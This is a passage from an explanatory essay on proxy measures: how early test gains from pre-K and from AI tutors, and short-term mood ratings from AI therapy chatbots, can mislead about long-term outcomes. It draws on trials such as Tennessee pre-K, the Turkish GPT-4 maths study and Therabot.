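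Sixth-grade scores are themselves a proxy for how children fare as adults. The researchers kept following the children through high school under a grant that ended in June 2025, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* (2021). Vanderbilt University's site for the trial lists findings only up to sixth grade, so nobody outside the team can yet say whether fewer of these children graduated.

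### What might have gone wrong

The curriculum may be one reason the pre-K children's test scores later fell behind. The largest early gain, 0.41 SD, was in naming letters and reading words, while understanding of spoken sentences rose by only 0.09 SD. Durkin and colleagues suggest that pre-K classes concentrate on skills that can be fully mastered, such as knowing the 26 letters, and neglect vocabulary, background knowledge and reasoning, which matter more as children get older. According to Brookings' *As many states look to expand pre-K programs*, two of the researchers, Dale Farran and Mark Lipsey, also wondered whether such academic teaching had put children off school. First-grade teachers rated the pre-K children's feelings about school 0.21 SD lower, but second-grade teachers saw no difference, even though the children's test scores fell behind that year.

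The alternative to pre-K may also have been better than its supporters assumed. Of the children in the consenting subsample who did not attend pre-K, 63 percent were at home with a parent, relative or other carer. Another 13 percent went to Head Start, the federal preschool programme for poor families, and 16 percent went to private centres. Durkin and colleagues speculate that a class of 20 four-year-olds needs so much control from adults that children get less practice at controlling themselves. They point to other studies in which children who had been in group care behaved worse at school. One of these studies found that pupils from the Abecedarian project, a small, intensive programme from the 1970s, were more aggressive in the early grades. Yet the project also improved their education and employment as adults, so a programme that worsens early behaviour can still help its pupils later.

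A third possible explanation is later schooling. Kindergarten teachers may spend their time on children who don't know their letters and leave the others to repeat what they learned in pre-K. Steve Barnett, NIEER's director, suggested in Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* that the problem might be how schools treat pre-K children between kindergarten and sixth grade. The two groups went on to schools and teachers of similar quality, so the pre-K children didn't simply end up with worse ones, but similar schools could still have treated the two groups differently. Among the 12 percent of children who had both better schools and better teachers, pre-K raised third-grade scores, although that group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

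Reviewers at Straight Talk on Evidence, a site that assesses trials of social programmes, add a more specific mechanism. Most pre-K classes are in elementary schools, so staff can refer a child to special education a year earlier. Some of those children may be developing slowly and would have caught up by kindergarten. Once they have the label, teachers may expect less of them and teach them less. Durkin and colleagues found that the share of waiting-list children in special education began to fall in second grade, while the share of pre-K children stayed steadier, as this account would predict. But the two groups' special education rates differed by only about 3 children in 100. To lower the whole pre-K group's average maths score by 0.178 SD, the label would have to have lowered each of those children's scores by about 6 SD, so it can explain only a small part of the harm.

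Barnett said that no one knew what had gone wrong. That is still a fair summary, because the trial compared pre-K with no offer of pre-K and did not vary the curriculum, the children's care at home or their later teaching.

### How sound is the trial?

The evidence for the early gain is weaker than the evidence for the later harm. In the first year, the state allowed the researchers to contact parents only by post, and 24 percent consented. In the second year, the researchers could ask during the application, and 68 percent consented. Straight Talk on Evidence notes that parents in the control group were less likely to consent, so the two groups of children whose parents consented may have differed from the start. Lipsey and colleagues adjusted for the children's first test scores and family background, but the analysis is still closer to a matched comparison than to a randomised one.

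Two findings make the early gain more believable. Durkin and colleagues found that attending had an effect of −0.23 SD on sixth-grade maths in the subsample alone, fairly close to the −0.33 SD in the full sample. A separate study of a representative sample of 155 pre-K classes compared children who had just finished the year with children who were just starting because their birthdays had made them wait. The first group did better after adjustment for age. This method cannot show later effects, because by the following year both groups have been to pre-K.

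By sixth grade, Durkin and colleagues' seven-year trial lacked outcome data for roughly one child in ten, but the share missing differed by less than 2 percentage points between the two groups. When the researchers estimated the missing values and reran the analysis, the test results hardly changed. The effects on special education and major disciplinary offences became smaller and were no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that pre-K lowered test scores is stronger than the evidence that it caused serious misbehaviour.

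Preschool studies are often flawed because parents who seek out a place may also do more for their children at home. Farran told The Hechinger Report that this could not explain the Tennessee results, because every parent in the trial had applied for a place. Few other studies have this safeguard. *A Systematic Review of Research Designs* examined 120 reports on state and local pre-K from 2000 to 2021, and most came from studies without a valid comparison group. The problem remains even in large samples. Arean (2026), in *New 20-year study proves pre-K impacts a child's academic future*, describes an analysis of 400,000 pupils in Miami-Dade County, where those who had attended public pre-K did better through high school than those from home-based childcare. The advantage may have come partly from whatever led their parents to choose one over the other.

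Barnett's main objection, reported by The Hechinger Report, was that people should not generalise from Tennessee to other places. Durkin and colleagues reply that the programme was above average on the usual measures of quality, and that its gains at kindergarten entry compared well with those in more than a dozen other states. But early gains were the proxy that failed to reveal the later harm in Tennessee, so similar gains elsewhere are weak evidence about whether other states' programmes do the same harm.

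The programme has also changed since 2010. In April 2026 NIEER (2026) praised Tennessee's efforts to raise quality and called for a new evaluation.

### When test gains fade but lives improve

An earlier Tennessee experiment, Project STAR, produced almost the opposite pattern. In the mid-1980s, schools randomly assigned nearly 12,000 children to classes in kindergarten and the next three grades. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2010), in *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, followed those children into their working lives. They judged the quality of each child's class by the classmates' test scores at the end of the year, a measure that reflects the teacher, the other pupils and anything else that helped the class learn.

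Children who had been in better kindergarten classes earned more as adults and were more likely to go to college, although their advantage on tests had almost vanished in later grades. Harvard Magazine's *Charts of economist Raj Chetty's findings about kindergarten teachers' influence* (2010) describes how the researchers used the test gain in each grade to predict the gain in earnings. The tiny test gains in later grades implied almost no benefit. The kindergarten gain therefore gave a better prediction than the later gains, even though the later ones were measured closer to adulthood.

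Chetty and colleagues found that gains in non-cognitive measures, which cover behaviour and attitudes to work, lasted after the gains in test scores had disappeared. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises randomised trials, these skills accounted for more of the rise in earnings than test scores did. Class size, which the experiment was designed to study, had no significant effect on earnings at age 27, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

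The evidence on Head Start is less settled. In a national randomised trial, its pupils gained in literacy and language, but the gains had disappeared by the end of kindergarten. Deming (2009), in *Early Childhood Intervention and Life-Cycle Skill Development*, compared children who had attended Head Start with siblings who had not. Their test scores converged, but those who had attended did 0.23 SD better on an index of outcomes in young adulthood. That would close a third of the gap between children from median-income families and children from the poorest quarter of families. Deming estimated that this gain was about 80 percent of the benefit of model programmes such as Perry Preschool, a small, expensive project from the 1960s.

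Comparing siblings removes many differences between families, but it doesn't account for why a parent sent one child to Head Start and kept the other at home. Deming's result has also not held up well. Pages, Lukes and colleagues (2019) added ten years of data on the same people and found no significant effect on earnings and mixed effects on other adult outcomes. Among children born later, the effects were mostly negative, and for all cohorts combined they were about zero. Deming's adult outcomes were also partly proxies, because the people studied were in their early twenties and had most of their working lives ahead of them.

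The evidence from Boston is stronger, because the city used lotteries to fill places in its public preschools. In *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston*, Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters (2023) compared children who won a place with those who lost. Attending had no detectable effect on state test scores at any stage they examined, but it raised the share who finished high school, took the SAT (a college entrance exam) and went to college, and lowered the share who spent time in juvenile detention. Fortune (2022) gives the gains as 6 percentage points for graduation, 8.5 for taking the SAT and 8.3 for going to college on time. An evaluation based only on state test scores would have missed these benefits.

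Parag Pathak, one of the economists, told MIT News that behaviour was probably part of the explanation, since many things besides test scores influence whether someone goes to college. The Tennessee results fit that explanation in one respect, because pre-K children there had more disciplinary offences, while those in Boston had fewer. If pre-K affects later success mainly through behaviour, the discipline records are a worse sign for Tennessee's pupils than the maths scores.

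The effects of pre-K can also differ within a state. Mikdash (2026) found that Texas pre-K raised high-school graduation and earnings at 27 by about 4 percent in districts that served both three- and four-year-olds, but had no effect on either in districts that served mainly four-year-olds. She suggests that funding explains the difference, because access alone did not seem to help.

### Why the gains fade

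Fade-out is the shrinking of a measured effect after a programme ends. Durkin and colleagues, citing two reviews led by the psychologist Drew Bailey, write that almost all early-childhood programmes produce gains at first and then lose a large part of them. Some lose them within a year, as in Tennessee, and others more slowly.

In Tennessee, the pre-K children lost their lead because the other children caught up, although the word "fadeout" suggests that children forget what they learned. The clearest example is the children who were learning English as a second language. On the tests' growth scale, those in pre-K went from 378 to 402 points during the year, while those not in pre-K went from 378 to 392. In kindergarten the pre-K group gained another 32 points and the other group gained 44, which put it slightly ahead. The pre-K children kept learning, but their head start was in things that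 kindergarten teaches everyone.

These children had also made by far the largest early gains, 0.67 SD compared with 0.23 SD for native English speakers. An official who used scores at the end of pre-K to give places to the children who would benefit most would have put them first. A year later, their lead was gone as well.

The skills a programme teaches therefore matter as much as how well it teaches them. Bailey and colleagues argue that a lasting effect requires skills that meet three conditions: teaching can change them, later learning depends on them, and children would not have acquired them anyway. Letter names can be taught and later learning depends on them, but children would learn them anyway. Attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it) may meet the last two conditions, but teachers don't know how to improve them reliably. Durkin and colleagues mention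 a pre-K curriculum that was designed to do so but improved none of the skills it targeted, either at first or later.

Catching up explains why an effect on tests disappears, but not why earnings or college attendance should rise afterwards. For those to rise, the programme must have changed something the tests didn't measure. Behaviour is the leading candidate, partly because of the results from Project STAR and Boston, and partly because children with more self-control grow up to be healthier and better off, even after allowing for social class and IQ. But the self-control finding is a correlation, the same kind of evidence that misled cardiologists about extra heartbeats. As Durkin and colleagues point out, nobody knows whether self-control instilled by a programme brings the same benefits as self-control a child develops without one. Better behaviour also doesn't always last. In Tennessee,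 kindergarten teachers rated the programme's children higher, but the advantage had reversed by the end of first grade.

### Deciding on the basis of an early gain

A test gain at the end of a programme is good evidence that the teaching worked on the skills in the test. That may be all a teacher needs to know when choosing between two ways of teaching letters. But a legislator deciding whether to fund a year of school also needs to know what the children would have learned without it, and how soon. If a kindergarten class or an AI tutor will bring everyone to the same level within months, the programme mostly taught those skills earlier, and some other benefit has to justify it.

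Cancelling a programme because its test gains had faded would be just as wrong. If Boston had done so, it would have lost a sizeable rise in college attendance. Fade-out removes one reason to expect a long-run benefit, but the results from Project STAR and Boston show that there can be others. The Tennessee results show that there can also be harm, which officials would have missed if they had stopped measuring once the scores were level. School records make it fairly cheap to keep tracking pupils, and when a programme has more applicants than places, a lottery is a fair way to choose among them and also creates a comparison group.

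These results cannot be combined into a rate at which early test scores fail as proxies, because the studies differ too much. The Tennessee trial compared pre-K with mostly home care for poor four-year-olds around 2010. Project STAR, a generation earlier, compared better and worse classes among children who were all in school. The siblings in Deming's study were born between 1976 and 1986, and Boston's preschools were open to families of any income. The outcomes also differ, from sixth-grade maths to earnings at 27. Researchers have not run enough similar trials to measure a trial-level association, as they did for bone density and hip fractures.

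## AI tutors: practice scores and later unassisted performance

Unlike the tests at the end of preschool, students' practice scores with an AI tutor may not measure what they can do by themselves, because the tutor helps to produce the scores. Psychologists distinguish between performance, which is how well someone does during practice with whatever help is available, and learning, which is what they can still do later without that help.

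Some ways of studying lower students' scores during practice but improve learning. If the thirteen-year-old from the first section does twelve linear equations tonight, the method stays fresh and she gets most of them right. If she does four tonight, four on Thursday and four next week, she forgets part of the method each time and makes more mistakes, but having to recall it strengthens her memory. Testing herself helps for the same reason, whereas rereading a worked example feels easier but hardly exercises her memory. *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) summarises research in which spaced practice reliably beat cramming and self-testing produced more lasting knowledge than rereading. Students even benefit from attempting questions before a lesson, although they get most of them wrong.

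A developer who adjusts a tutor to maximise practice scores would tend to remove spacing and self-testing, because both can lower those scores. The other signals a tutoring system collects are also ambiguous. A quick answer can come from fluency or from copying, and a long session can reflect effort or confusion. A pupil may give a high rating because the tutor made the work easy. A short unassisted test at the end of the session is a better measure, but the pupil has had little time to forget the material.

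### The Turkish trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) showed early on how far practice scores and learning can diverge. The randomised trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils over four 90-minute maths sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some pupils practised with a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others had a version that used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook (Knowledge at Wharton).

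KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils who used a plain chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than the control group, but scored 17 percent lower on a later test without AI. Pupils who used a chatbot that gave hints solved 127 percent more practice problems and scored about the same as the control group on the test.

The practice scores ranked the two chatbots correctly. But a school that used those scores to decide whether to introduce a chatbot at all would have expected a large benefit from either one, when the plain version did harm and the other made no difference. The results for the plain chatbot look like the surrogate paradox, probably because pupils could raise their practice scores by copying answers. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, so they would probably raise practice scores further without helping pupils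 learn any more from copying.

### Asking for answers or explanations

AI help can worsen people's later unassisted performance within 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the largest, participants solved three easy fraction problems alone and then worked on eleven more, with GPT-5 in a sidebar for a randomly chosen group. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three final problems. People who had lost the AI solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for people who had never had it.

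An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, 57 against 74 percent, but this was probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people who couldn't do fractions could pass that check by copying from the AI. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 76 against 89 percent.

In all three experiments, people who had lost access to the AI also skipped more problems, although in the largest the difference could easily be due to chance. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence. But participants earned a flat fee of about $3, and pupils preparing for an exam might try harder.

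Most of the harm was among people who had asked for answers. In the largest experiment, 61 percent of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one, although the groups had done about equally well on the opening problems. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they do not know whether the harm would have lasted even a few hours.

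AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half, chosen at random, could use AI. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others (0.28 SD) on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), though the evidence for this later gain is weaker. Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain, which fell to 0.15 SD when the researchers excluded students who admitted breaking the test rules. Neither students nor supervisors reported any rule-breaking on the later test.

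The essays were a much less reliable proxy than the tests. Among the students who used AI, 9 percent had it do the work for them, and graders rated their essays 1.5 SD above those of students without AI. When they wrote about the same topic a week later without help, their essays were 0.14 SD worse. Students who had used AI mainly for explanations started 0.09 SD ahead and were 0.23 SD ahead a week later. A teacher who judged by the first essays would have recommended the wrong way to use AI. These figures are imprecise, and the 9 percent is about six students.

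The students' own impressions were also a poor guide to AI's effect on their learning. Students with AI enjoyed the task more and scored higher on the later test, but rated their knowledge no higher than students without AI did. Students who had worked without AI guessed that AI would have added 25.5 points to their test score, more than six times the actual effect.

Trials that randomly steer learners toward different uses of the same AI give better evidence that the type of use matters. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, steering learners away from having the AI do the work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 experiments that compared learning with and without various AI tools. Learners who had used AI scored 0.19 SD higher on unassisted tests on average, so the loss among Turkish pupils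 with the plain chatbot is not typical.

### Study time on a mathematics platform

Contractor and Reyes limited every student to 35 minutes, and most used all of it, but students doing homework can use AI to finish sooner. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, a commercial maths platform. Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that involve reading and moving a graph on the screen, which are harder to give to a chatbot.

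In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to the time they spent on graph problems. The drop was 27 percent in college, 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school. There was no detectable change in fifth grade, where children probably have less freedom to use chatbots.

Students sped up on word problems only in unsupervised placement tests. If they had simply become more efficient, they should have sped up in supervised tests too.

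To see whether students still knew the material, the researchers examined 6,698 answers to questions that the platform had picked at random in supervised tests. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If 70 percent of students would otherwise have answered correctly, this fall would reduce the share to about 64 percent. The true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 percent, which would raise the share from 70 percent to about 81 percent. Anyone who relied on the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were learning more.

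The evidence against AI here is circumstantial, because nobody randomised access to ChatGPT and the researchers could not see who used it. They also took study times and test answers from separate sets of records, so they did not link each student's study time to that student's answers. Contractor and Reyes cite more direct evidence from Strömberg and colleagues, who studied secondary students in China. They found that AI use lowered exam scores mainly among students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored just as well.

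### From one hour to five months

Many studies of AI tutors stop at the end of a session. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. The 2,383 participants took a practice exam, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took another exam without help. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. The average gain from AI was 0.58 points smaller than the gain from human tutors. This met the researchers' standard for treating the two as equal, although they could not establish equality for the verbal sections alone.

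Northcutt and colleagues did not retest participants later, so they cannot say whether people remembered as much from an AI tutor as from a human one. In the maths sections, faster AI replies correlated with more messages from students, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains on a test at the end of the same session. Because these are only correlations, a developer who optimised reply speed, message counts or correct practice might not increase those gains or improve later performance.

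An AI tutor's early advantage can shrink as soon as pupils move to a new topic. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils in five British schools, run by Google and the maths platform Eedi. Pupils who got a question wrong received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with an AI tutor whose messages a human checked. When they retried the same question, 93 percent succeeded after the AI chat, 91 percent after the human chat and 65 percent after the hint. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 66, 61 and 56 percent. The AI's lead over the hint fell from 28 percentage points to 10, which is still a worthwhile benefit.

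Akgun and Toker compared three kinds of AI practice among 89 undergraduates in a statistics course, waiting seven weeks to measure the results. All the students began with AI-guided questions, a lesson and a test, and were then randomly assigned to a group. One group answered spaced questions that the AI adapted to their earlier answers, another answered spaced questions in a fixed order, and the third had equally spaced sessions in which they asked the AI whatever they liked. At the end of the semester, the groups averaged 78, 75 and 67 out of 100 respectively, and only the difference between 78 and 67 was statistically significant. No group practised without AI, so the study can't show whether practising with AI is better than practising without it.

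In this study, the groups' conversations with the AI were about equally long, so measuring how much students used it would have missed the difference between the groups. The test right after the lesson was also a poor proxy, because it explained almost none of the variation in students' later scores and effort. This is a reason not to rely on immediate tests alone, though the study was too small to prove them useless.

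The longest of these trials, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), followed pupils through a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All pupils had the same lessons and chatbot. For a random half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem, using the pupil's code and chatbot conversations to estimate what they knew. The other half worked through a fixed sequence. Among the 770 pupils in the analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without devices. The gain was 0.22 SD for beginners and close to zero for pupils who already knew some programming.

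Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, so using that number as a proxy would have missed the benefit. Time spent and attempts made statistically accounted for nearly all of the gain, although Chung and colleagues warn that this relationship may not be causal. Longer study time went with better results here, as in the research on homework in China, but a developer could also increase study time by making the problems confusing.

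The pupils in Taipei took their exam at the end of the course, so even this trial does not show what they remembered months later. Few studies last as long as this trial did. Chung and colleagues counted 44 studies of ChatGPT's effect on learning performance, and 31 of them lasted eight weeks or less. Money is one reason. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of AI help in a university course on proofs, stopped collecting data after the third midterm, before the final exam, because of its budget.

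### Searching clickstream data for a faster measure

A developer who wants to compare hundreds of hints cannot run a five-month trial of each one. In *Effective Evaluation of Online Learning Interventions with Surrogate Measures* (2023), Prihar, Vanacore and colleagues looked for a measure, based on a pupil's clicks on the next problem, that could stand in for a test score. They used 31 experiments on ASSISTments, an online maths platform, which provided 51 comparisons between ways of teaching or helping pupils. Like medical researchers measuring trial-level association, they checked how closely the effects on each candidate measure matched the effects on a test at the end of the assignment.

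The best measure was whether pupils got the next problem right on their first try, without help. Effects on this measure had a correlation of 0.62 with effects on the test (an R² of about 0.38). Asking for help was almost as informative (−0.59, since pupils who needed more help did worse), but the number of attempts (−0.16) and the response time (0.04) were poor predictors. Neural networks that read the whole sequence of clicks did no better than the next-problem measure. Prihar and colleagues suggest that this measure did well because the test consisted of a few more problems of the same kind.

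Even a correlation of 0.62 is too weak to settle most individual choices. A longer manuscript of *Effective Evaluation of Online Learning Interventions with Surrogate Measures* reports five statistically significant differences on the test and six on the next problem, but only one comparison was significant on both. The two measures never significantly contradicted each other, but this is limited evidence that they agree, because they could have done so only in that one comparison.

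The correlation may also overstate how good the measure is. If chance puts stronger pupils in one group, that group will do better on both the next problem and the test, so the two estimated effects will agree even if the hints made no difference. Few of the 51 comparisons showed clear effects, so some of the correlation could have come from these chance differences between groups.

The study also did not test whether the measure predicts lasting knowledge. Pupils took the test straight after the assignment, and Prihar and colleagues themselves doubt that such a test measures learning rather than performance. Some assignments required pupils to get three answers in a row right before finishing, which would have brought both groups to a similar level before the test and hidden differences between them. The data also predate ChatGPT, and getting the next problem right may be much weaker evidence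 of learning when a pupil can ask a chatbot for the answer.

### Using a delayed test without help

For an AI tutor, a delayed test without help is a far better proxy than assisted practice. In the Turkish trial, removing the help turned an apparent gain into a loss, and the gain Contractor and Reyes measured roughly halved after a week. In the example of the hint styles, the tutor could set the girl a few new equations two weeks later with the hints switched off. It should choose the equations at random, because an adaptive tutor tends to give stronger pupils harder questions, which would distort the comparison. For this reason, Rismanchian and colleagues restricted their analysis of lasting knowledge to randomly chosen questions. Someone also has to make sure that pupils are working alone.

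The result would still be a proxy for her attainment years later. If the rest of her class learns the same method next term, her advantage may fade out, as the early gains did in Tennessee. An algebra test could also miss changes in how she approaches other work. Liu and colleagues worry that people who get used to instant answers will give up sooner on anything difficult, which could matter more in the long run than a few marks in algebra. None of these trials followed learners for more than five months, so nobody yet knows whether AI tutors that raise scores on delayed tests also raise attainment years later.

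## AI therapy and emotional support: mood after a session and health months later

A developer can test an AI tutor by having students solve a few equations without hints. There is no test this simple for an AI that offers therapy or emotional support, so its developers rely mainly on how people use it and how they say they feel. Suppose a man is convinced that his headaches mean he has a brain tumour, although his doctor has examined him and found nothing wrong. He types his fears into a chatbot.

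The developers can see the length of the user's messages immediately, and by the next night they know whether he has come back. At the end of the conversation, the app can ask about his mood and satisfaction. After a week or two, it can ask about what psychologists call the therapeutic alliance, the trust and collaboration between patient and therapist. Symptom questionnaires usually come every week or two. The long-term outcomes are whether he recovers, stays well, can do his job and gets on with his family, and these take months or years to observe.

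Most trials use the same two symptom questionnaires. The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) covers nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest. People rate how often each one has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 27. The Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD-7) works the same way for seven symptoms of anxiety, with a total from 0 to 21. On both, a score of 10 or more usually counts as at least moderate illness.

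Symptom scores are closer to the long-run outcome than mood ratings are, because symptoms are part of the illness. But they can still be misleading. For example, someone who has stopped leaving the house may report little anxiety because they no longer encounter anything that frightens them.

### Relief that doesn't last

If a chatbot tells a man who is anxious about his headaches that they are almost certainly harmless, his anxiety will probably fall within a minute. But the doubt comes back, and he has learned that asking makes it go away, so he asks again the next night. His mood improves during each conversation, but the habit of seeking reassurance, which keeps him ill, gets stronger.

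A therapist might instead use exposure therapy, in which people deliberately face what they fear without escaping or seeking reassurance. They do this until they learn that the fear fades by itself and that they can bear the uncertainty. The man might write down "I could have a tumour" and leave the thought unanswered. His anxiety would rise during the first sessions and fall over the following weeks.

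Reassurance would therefore score better than exposure on a mood rating at the end of the first conversation, much as the plain chatbot beat the textbook on practice scores in the Turkish trial. It would also score better on return visits, because a man who needs reassurance comes back every night but may never open the app again once he has recovered.

Distress isn't a sign that therapy is working, either. For years, counsellors encouraged people to relive painful events in a way that seems to have done them no good.

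### Debriefing after trauma

In the 1980s, it became common to offer people a single session, known as debriefing, soon after an accident, an assault or another shock. The person described what had happened and how it felt, and the counsellor explained that such reactions were normal. Debriefing was meant to relieve distress and prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive the event, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on guard.

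Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) report in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* that debriefing was compulsory for some police officers in Britain and for bank employees in Britain and Australia. Its supporters cited its popularity and said it met important needs. Counsellors would also have seen many clients get better, because a large share of people who have symptoms in the first weeks after a trauma recover without treatment.

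Rose and colleagues found 15 randomised trials, most of poor quality. When they pooled the comparable ones, they found no evidence that debriefing prevented PTSD or reduced depression or anxiety. One trial of burns patients measured PTSD at 13 months and found that the odds of having it were 2.5 times as high after debriefing (confidence interval 1.2 to 5.1). The debriefed patients happened to have worse burns, so the true harm may be smaller.

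*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Hobbs and colleagues, 2003) reports the longest follow-up, from a trial at a hospital in Oxford with 106 people who had been in road accidents. Some of them, chosen at random, had an hour of debriefing, mostly within two days. Three years later, those people had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more difficulty with everyday life than the others. Debriefing seemed to worsen trauma symptoms mainly in patients who had been very distressed at the start. Those of them who were debriefed still had symptoms, whereas the rest recovered to about the level of everyone else.

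That last contrast is based on about 17 people, because the researchers could assess only 61 of the 106 after three years. The very distressed patients who received debriefing also had worse injuries, and the evidence of harm weakened when the researchers adjusted for this. But none of the trials in the review showed a clear reduction in trauma symptoms, and Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

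Debriefing and exposure therapy both make people confront something painful. Mayou and colleagues speculate that debriefing people so soon after an accident may interfere with normal recovery or encourage them to brood. They view favorably psychological treatments that start somewhat later, for people whose problems persist. Ratings of distress during a session might be similar for both debriefing and exposure therapy, so they would not show which one helps.

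### The Cambridge-Somerville boys

People can approve of a programme for decades even if it has harmed them. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study began in 1939 in two cities next to Boston. Psychologists matched boys aged 5 to 13 in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*). The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, tutored them in reading and arithmetic, and advised their families. Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 showed no effect on crime.

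In the late 1970s, the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all of the 506 participants, who were by then in their forties. In *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (McCord, 1978), she contrasted the favourable opinions of the men who had had counsellors with how their lives had turned out. According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, these men were more likely than the control group to have symptoms of alcoholism, signs of mental illness and stress-related conditions such as high blood pressure. Those who had committed a crime were also more likely than offenders in the control group to have committed several, and the counselled men had not done better on any outcome.

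A man who remembers the trips and the kindness cannot know how his life would have gone without them, so his opinion could hardly have revealed the harm, and only the comparison with the other boys could. Similarly, someone who credits a chatbot with getting him through a bad year cannot know how that year would have gone without it.

Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane point out that when McCord could not find one member of a pair, she kept the other in the analysis, which gave up some of the protection that matching provides. She lost so few men that this probably made little difference. More importantly, Welsh and colleagues looked at deaths 72 years after the programme and found no significant difference between the groups. Eighteen of the men with counsellors and 14 of the others had died before the age of 40, so the programme may not have shortened lives. Nobody has established why it would have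 caused the other harms, although one leading theory is that the boys picked up bad behaviour from each other.

### Trials of AI therapy

The main trials of AI therapy measure symptoms rather than users' approval, and compare users with people who did not get the chatbot. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had trained on dialogues based on established therapies. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, then remained available without prompts for another four.

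Symptoms had improved more among Therabot users than among people on the waiting list at four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports average symptom reductions of 51 percent for depression, 31 percent for anxiety and 19 percent for concerns about weight and body image.

Those percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. Suppose a woman's PHQ-9 score drifts between 8 and 16 over a year, and she signs up in a week when it is 16. Her next score will probably be lower whatever the app does. The comparison with the waiting list removes this problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of therapy from the effects of daily attention and expecting to get better. People on a waiting list may also put off looking for other help.

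One of the researchers, Nicholas Jacobson, compared the results to those of the best outpatient therapy, but the trial had no group with a human therapist. Heinz and colleagues call for one in future research. The eight-week result is also weaker evidence of lasting benefit than it appears, because users still had the chatbot. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, so the results are for a chatbot with close human supervision.

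In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomised 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of conversations with an AI, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. The table shows how much more the AI group's scores improved than those of the other two groups.

| Measure at 12 weeks | AI compared with group therapy | AI compared with waiting list |
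|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7, out of 21) | 2.17 points | 2.15 points |
| Depression (PHQ-9, out of 27) | | 1.99 points |
| PTSD symptoms | no difference | no difference |
| Well-being | 5.72 points | 9.16 points |

A student's GAD-7 score would improve by two points if one symptom went from "nearly every day" to "several days" and the other six stayed the same. That is a modest benefit on average, although some students may have gained much more.

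The AI's lead in reducing anxiety was the same over group therapy as over the waiting list, so group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did in this trial. That makes the AI's advantage over group therapy less impressive. Shoshani and colleagues followed the students for another three months, but these main results are from the end of the 12 weeks, when the students had just stopped using the AI.

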